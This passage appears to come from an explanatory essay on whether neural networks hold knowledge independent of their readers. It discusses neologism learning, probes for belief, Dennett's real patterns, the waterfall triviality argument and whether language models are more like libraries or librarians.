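Schut and colleagues taught by example partly because they had no words for the concepts they were teaching. They could describe one concept only roughly, as manoeuvres that span the board. They note that any description in existing words will make a new concept resemble old ones.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim conclude that people should coin new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts, partly because people tend to see what they expect when a label is familiar. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single activation that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". A new name would have reminded people that the activation probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. A new word can also be combined with other words, so people could ask for an answer that is good by the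 machine's standard but short.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim grant that a longer description in existing words might do instead of a new word, but they compare this to having to explain what a house is every time one mentions a house. They also accept that referring to a concept is different from understanding it. A name for the idea behind move 37 would let Go players discuss it, but wouldn't help them find the next such move.

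One method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding, while every other weight stays fixed. To capture the model's own idea of a good answer, researchers had Gemma, an open model, write several answers to each question and score them. They then trained the new word so that asking for an answer of that kind favoured the highest-scoring answers over the lowest. When a prompt asked for an answer that was "extremely" the new word, Gemma's average score for the result was 3.8 out of 5. When it asked for one that was "extremely not" the new word, the average was 3.2, and one of the answers was a refusal to give a recipe for tiramisu. A person can learn from such outputs that Gemma gives refusals low scores, which is a modest discovery about the model's standard rather than a human one.

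Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, checked what such words convey. They trained words for seven simple kinds of answer, then asked the model what each word meant. A second model condensed its replies into a description. To test the description, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and measured how much of the difference between ordinary answers and the training examples it reproduced:

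| Kind of answer | New word | Description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions are evidence that a model can put into English something it learned only from examples. But part of their success may come from how the first model wrote rather than what it wrote about the word, because the second model had access to both.

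Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the single-sentence word. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median for Gemini, a different model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. "Lack" passes their test but would tell a person almost nothing, so the test measures what a word conveys to a model. Neither set of experiments tested whether people could learn a concept from the new words.

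People already had most of these concepts. One exception was the concept of an answer to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. People can define this property but could hardly recognise it by reading. The word for it carried the concept from one model to another without any person acquiring it. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when prompted with the word, and 28% of the time when given five examples instead.

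### Was the concept there before anyone learned it?

It is natural to say that AlphaZero already had the 13 concepts and the grandmasters learned them. AlphaZero was choosing the surprising moves before anyone searched its activations, and an earlier version of the network could learn from the examples with no person involved, so the ability to find those moves didn't depend on human pupils.

That ability belongs to the whole system, though, and the moves the players studied came from the search as well as the network. AlphaZero may work out some of what they learned while it plays, rather than store it in its weights.

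The division of that ability into 13 concepts also depends a good deal on the researchers' choices. They defined a concept as a sparse direction, assumed that one concept explains a whole plan, and required that a pupil of a certain strength be able to learn it. Other choices would probably have produced a different list. The filters also don't intervene on these directions to test whether AlphaZero's later layers use them.

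On the rival view, teacher and learner produced the concepts together. AlphaZero supplied good moves, the researchers grouped them, and each grandmaster formed an idea to explain them. Schut and colleagues say it isn't immediately clear what the positions grouped under one concept have in common. A player could get better at solving those positions by forming an idea that overlaps with the concept's vector without matching it, just as a pupil may learn to spot good sacrifices by a different rule from the teacher's.

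If the vector marks a concept that AlphaZero already had, people who study the vector's examples separately should come to agree about which new positions the concept applies to, and their judgements should follow the vector's scores. If each learner supplies the unifying idea, they should agree about the examples but disagree about unfamiliar positions. The study's results can't show which view is right, because no two grandmasters received the same set of concepts.

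## Is there knowledge in a network apart from any reader?

Realists about encoded knowledge think a good reader discovers what was already there, as Johann Galle did when he saw Neptune through a telescope. They don't think the knowledge is like the constellation Orion. Orion's stars lie at very different distances from Earth, and people grouped them into a hunter only because of how they look from here. Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if the best interpretation of its behaviour ascribes that belief to it, so their account of belief refers to interpreters.

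Someone who says that a network's knowledge is relative to a reader may be making any of three claims:

- *Evidence is relative.* Whether a reader can detect what a network encodes depends on the reader's tools, data and concepts.
- *Content is relative.* What an internal state stands for depends on who interprets it.
- *Existence is relative.* Without a reader, the network contains no knowledge at all.

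Neptune existed before anyone had the telescopes needed to detect it. Similarly, in the invented landmark network, a quadratic probe can read the city and a linear probe can't, but the activations and their effects are the same whichever probe is used. Experiments that compare probes, prompts and describers mostly support only the claim that evidence depends on the reader. The claims about content and existence need other arguments.

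### Explanations already inside the network

One argument for realism starts from the success of networks on new inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose the *Explanatory View Hypothesis*, which holds that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. A network that had only memorised its training data would fail on new inputs, so one that succeeds must have picked up regularities in the data. The computations it performs with those regularities explain its answers, whether or not anyone has worked them out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal statement of these computations the *ur-explanation*.

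On this view, an explanation can give all the right outputs and still be wrong. Suppose a network adds 2, 3 and 4 by computing 2 + 3 = 5 and then 5 + 4 = 9, and someone explains its answer as 3 + 4 = 7 and then 2 + 7 = 9. The explanation is *behaviourally faithful*, because it gives the same output as the network for any three numbers. But it isn't *explanatorily faithful*, because that requires the intermediate steps to match the network's activations at each layer, and the network never computes 7.

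Nobody can compare an explanation directly with the ur-explanation, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely on the no-miracles argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made famous. It holds that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they weren't at least approximately true. They apply it first to networks, whose accurate predictions would be a miracle if their internal structure corresponded to nothing in the world. They then apply it to researchers' explanations. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer and the effects of intervening on them, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the network worked quite differently.

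Arguments from success can mislead when most candidate explanations are wrong. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 possible explanations is right and sure to pass a test, while 1% of the wrong ones pass by luck. About ten wrong explanations then pass for every right one, so an explanation that passes has only about a one in eleven chance of being right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that an earlier formal version of the no-miracles argument made this mistake, and refer to a later one that avoids it. They also warn that the statistical tests researchers use may be much too weak to establish faithfulness.

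They then conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, which doesn't follow. A network's success suggests that its structure corresponds to something in the world, but several descriptions may capture that structure equally well. Sutter and colleagues' theorem makes the problem worse, since a flexible enough alignment map can match a network with any algorithm for its task. Realists who want a single explanation need some independent limit on such maps.

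Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Their example is sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Depending on the researcher's settings, the dictionary may contain one broad feature or several narrower ones, and researchers have no principled way to choose between the results. Many researchers treat this as a defect, but Williams and colleagues compare it to biology, where organs, cells and molecules are all real parts of the same animal, and the level that matters most depends on what the biologist wants to explain.

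That comparison doesn't support the claim that existence is relative. A surgeon's interest in organs doesn't create them, and neither does a chemist's interest in molecules. People's purposes can determine which true description they choose without making it true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that the best explanation depends on an interpreter's existing concepts and goals, so someone who only needs to steer a model can accept a cruder explanation than someone who has to guarantee its safety.

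Ayonrinde and Jaburi also allow that a network might use "alien concepts", which no person could ever understand. Such concepts would still affect the network's behaviour, so they would exist without any human reader. If they were common, however, researchers could never extract most of the explanations that the hypothesis promises. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand everything important in such systems, or at least most of it, but they offer no argument for this.

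### What would settle what a network believes?

Finding a structure that affects a network's behaviour doesn't show what the structure represents, or whether the network believes it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, a system could be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even the complete sentence doesn't show whether the system has this as a goal, expects it to happen or is only supposing it.

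Chalmers therefore proposes *thought logging*, which would record a system's attitudes to whole propositions over time. A log for a chess program might contain the goal of winning, a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, because anyone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes "Paris is in France or pigs can fly" and endlessly many similar propositions. The log could be limited to currently active attitudes, which a network would encode in its activations. Its weights would encode standing beliefs, like those a person keeps while asleep.

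The project has a precedent in a problem the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974. Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl and have to work out what he believes, wants and means. A year earlier, Donald Davidson had posed a similar problem in which the interpreter may use only behaviour. Chalmers would let the interpreter of a network use its weights, activations, inputs, outputs and training history, and relevant facts about the environment.

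To infer beliefs from these facts, the interpreter needs a theory of what gives an internal state its content. According to Chalmers, most such theories rely on the information a state carries or on how the system uses it, which Harding's criteria also include. Theories based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract matters like addition or democracy, and theories based on use often don't settle which of several contents a state has. Many theories now combine the two, but none is complete.

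The best argument against the view that a network's content depends on a reader would be a complete theory of how its beliefs follow from facts about its workings and history. The beliefs would then follow from those facts even if nobody ever derived them. Until we have such a theory, its possibility is a reason to look for one, but it doesn't prove that content is independent of readers.

Content may still depend on something outside the network. In Putnam's thought experiment, Twin Earth has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. When people there say "water", they mean XYZ. Suppose two language models have identical weights, but one learned from texts written on Earth and the other from texts written on Twin Earth. The same prompt produces the same activations in both, and every probe gives the same result. On Putnam's view, one model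 still represents H₂O and the other XYZ. This makes content relative to an environment and a history rather than to a reader, since an interpreter who confused the two planets would be wrong about what each model represents.

### Beliefs as real patterns

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) argues that a belief doesn't have to be a separate item inside the believer. Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. Ascribing beliefs and desires can provide such a description, since it lets people predict what someone will do without tracking every neuron.

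Some of Dennett's examples are pictures made of black and white dots with random errors. In an invented case with 900 dots, listing them one by one takes 900 bits. If the rule "ten black, then ten white, and so on" takes 50 bits to state and gets nine dots wrong, and specifying the position of each wrong dot takes about 10 bits, then the rule and its corrections take about 140 bits. That is shorter than the full list, so the pattern is real even though the picture doesn't follow it perfectly.

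A belief can be real in the same imperfect way. Chalmers describes a language model that researchers edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It advises people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome, as one would predict of someone who believed the tower was there. But when asked to complete "Rome has a tower called", it doesn't name the Eiffel Tower. Ascribing the belief therefore summarises part of the model's behaviour well but gets other parts wrong. An access table like the one for Jack would correct these errors, but it would be a longer description.

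On Dennett's interpretationism, a network that nobody had ever examined could still have beliefs, as long as ascribing them would compress and predict its behaviour. Because the account requires only a possible interpreter, it is closer to realism than it may sound, and it doesn't support the claim that the existence of knowledge is relative.

It does support the view that content depends, to a limited extent, on the interpreter. Suppose another rule for the dots takes 100 bits to state and gets four wrong. Its total is also about 140 bits, but the two rules disagree about some of the dots. Dennett holds that two interpretations of a person can differ in much the same way, and that there may be no further fact about which one gives the person's real beliefs. Most other interpretations would do far worse than either, so an interpreter can choose only among the few that do best.

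Interpretationists must also decide whether the description has to cover only a network's outputs, as in Davidson's problem, or its activations too, as Lewis's problem would allow. The right answers that Gekhman and colleagues' models never produced hardly figure in any pattern of outputs, but they can be part of a pattern that includes activations.

In *Is any pattern nonreal?* (2026), James McAllister discusses Dennett's idea and stresses that data contain many patterns, which makes it hard to tell which correspond to anything in the world. This is especially hard if an interpreter may describe the data in any way at all.

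### A waterfall that plays chess

Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every program of a certain simple kind. In 1992, John Searle suggested that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in its molecules' movement matches the program's structure. If they are right, what a system computes depends entirely on who describes it. This *triviality argument* is the most direct support for the claim that existence is relative, since a network would contain a computation only in the sense that a wall does.

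For example, a rock can be described as running a program that alternates between two states, A, B, A, B. Over four seconds, the rock's temperature changes, so it passes through four slightly different physical states, r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If r₁ and r₃ stand for A, and r₂ and r₄ for B, the rock runs the program under this mapping. A longer list of such pairings could match the states of a waterfall with those of a chess program.

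The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, replies by considering how someone would use the waterfall to choose a chess move. She would have to convert the position on the board into a starting state for the water, let it fall, and convert the final state into a move. Aaronson thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any method for making these conversions would solve the chess problem by itself. He conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that uses similar amounts of time and memory.

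The rock's mapping has the same flaw as the alignment map in Sutter and colleagues' proof, which contains the algorithm's answers. Whoever wrote the rock's mapping had to know the program's sequence of states already. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) restates the reply as a requirement on such mappings. Under this requirement, claiming that a waterfall and a chess program are equivalent means little unless one can demonstrate it by a method too weak to solve chess or simulate waterfalls on its own.

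Aaronson's question can be turned into a procedure for deciding whether an object contributes an ability:

1. Choose a task and a standard, such as playing strong chess.
2. Set a limit on the computation that the reader may do.
3. Find how well the best reader within that limit performs without the object.
4. Find how well the best reader within that limit performs with it.
5. Credit the object with a contribution only if the reader does better with it.

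The result depends on the limit. Suppose that it takes a reader 1,000 steps of computation to enter a position into a chess engine and read out the move, and a trillion steps to find an equally strong move unaided:

| Reader's limit per move | Alone | With a chess engine | With a waterfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | No move | No move | No move |
| 1,000 steps | Weak move | Strong move | Weak move |
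| 1 trillion steps | Strong move | Strong move | Strong move |

Of the three readers, only the one with 1,000 steps benefits from the engine, because the reader with 10 steps can't use it and the reader with a trillion doesn't need it. V-information and task complexity depend on resources in a similar way, since they also compare what a limited reader can do with and without some source of information.

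This dependence doesn't make the answer arbitrary. Once two people have agreed on the task and the limit, whether the engine helps depends on how it works, not on what they decide. If Aaronson's conjecture is right, nobody can make the waterfall pass by choosing a different limit. The conjecture is unproven, but the triviality argument works only if someone produces a mapping from waterfalls to good chess moves that takes little computation, and its defenders have shown only that a mapping exists.

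A realist can add that the engine still performs its computation when the reader is powerful enough not to need it. The procedure detects that computation only by how much it helps a limited reader, so the evidence for knowledge depends on the reader's resources. This removes the main reason to think that the existence of knowledge depends on them too.

### A rock and a lost map

Some writers have tried to define knowledge without mentioning readers. *The accumulation of knowledge* (Flint, 2021), a series of posts on the discussion site LessWrong, asks what it means, in purely physical terms, for knowledge to accumulate in one part of a closed system. Flint tries several definitions and finds a counterexample to each.

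One definition of knowledge is the mutual information between a region and its surroundings. By that definition, a rock lying in the open accumulates a great deal of knowledge. Light from nearby objects changes the state of its electrons, so the rock carries more and more information about those objects. But this information doesn't help the rock or anyone else act.

A later post, *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (Flint), considers a definition on which knowledge accumulates when it results in actions suited to the world. If a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline but the ship sinks before anyone can use the map, this definition implies that the crew's work produced no knowledge, which seems wrong.

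To include the unread map, the definition can count actions that the map would have guided if someone had read it. It must then also limit what the possible readers can do. Otherwise it would include the rock, because a sufficiently powerful reader could reconstruct the rock's surroundings from the state of its electrons. The same kind of limit separates the chess engine from the waterfall.

Flint's counterexamples don't prove that every observer-free definition must fail. They also depend on the judgement that the rock has no knowledge, and someone could reply that it has knowledge of a very basic and useless kind. If the judgement is right, it supports the view that information counts as knowledge only if some possible reader could use it. It doesn't follow that a reader has to exist, since the lines on the sunken map still match the coast.

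### When has a probe found a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four conditions that an internal representation should meet before people call it a belief. Each is a matter of degree:

- *Accuracy*: it should mostly distinguish true statements from false ones on subjects where the model can be expected to know the answers.
- *Coherence*: it should treat a statement and its negation as opposites, and different wordings of the same claim alike.
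- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading it should work across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model should rely on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output.

They apply some of these conditions to probes that Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained to tell true statements from false ones. The probes were highly accurate on the original data, which included statements like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements about common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, although they had let the probes train on other negated sentences. Judged by all four conditions, the result looks like this:

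| Condition | Azaria and Mitchell's probes |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good on the original statements, near chance once negations were included |
| Coherence | Poor, because adding "not" did not reliably reverse the verdict |
| Uniformity | Doubtful, because the method failed even on a small change of wording |
| Use | Unknown, because accuracy can't show whether the model relies on what the probe reads |

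The failure shows that these probes had not found a representation that behaves like a belief about penguins, but the models may still have had such beliefs. Other probes have handled negation in a model's middle layers, so the failure may only mean that the evidence is limited.

Some of the conditions also concern the reader more than the network. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, meaning that it makes a representation useful to people. If a model marked truth differently for every topic, it would in a sense track the truth, but researchers could not easily use that. Better tools might reveal a pattern in these differences, and the model would then meet the condition without having changed. The use condition doesn't depend on the reader in this way, because better tools can't make a model rely on a representation it ignores.

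### Libraries and librarians

A chess book would pass the test that the waterfall fails, because it helps a weak player find better moves. Yet nobody thinks the book plays chess or knows anything about it. Passing the test shows that an object contains something useful to a reader, but does not show whether the object itself knows anything. Lederman and Mahowald raise this question for language models in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024).

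The psychologist Alison Gopnik has described language models as a "cultural technology", like libraries and printing presses. Lederman and Mahowald use the name *bibliotechnism* for the view that models only store and process what people have written. A library contains knowledge for the people who read its books, but unlike a librarian, it has no beliefs of its own.

Models often write sentences that nobody has written before, which seems to be a problem for this view. Lederman and Mahowald first defend the view with the example of n-gram models, which choose each word according to how often short word sequences occur in human texts. An n-gram model can assemble a new sentence from familiar pieces, but the words keep the meanings that people gave them, so the sentence's meaning derives from its human sources.

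New names are harder to explain in this way. Suppose someone describes an unnamed hill behind her house and asks a model to name it. The model suggests "Heron Hill" and then uses the name to give directions. No earlier text used that name for that hill, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training data. Lederman and Mahowald call this the *novel reference problem*. They argue that bibliotechnism can account for such cases only by becoming more complicated, and that it then predicts models' behaviour less well than the hypothesis that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

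For an interpretationist, that difference in predictive success is evidence that models have these attitudes. Someone who thinks that belief requires more than a successful interpretation can accept the difference and still deny that models have them. Even if bibliotechnism is right, content does not depend on who is reading, because it comes from the people who wrote the texts, much as the content of "water" comes from the planet where people use the word.

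Unlike the books in a library, a network can also use the information it encodes. The later layers of Othello-GPT, for example, use the board state that earlier layers encode. A library with an automatic catalogue that searched its own records would do something similar, so internal use alone doesn't make a network comparable to a librarian. Chalmers would credit even a thermostat with a representation of the temperature and a goal, in a broad sense that doesn't require a mind. By that standard, Othello-GPT represents the board even when nobody is probing it. Whether it also has beliefs about the board depends on what belief requires beyond representation.
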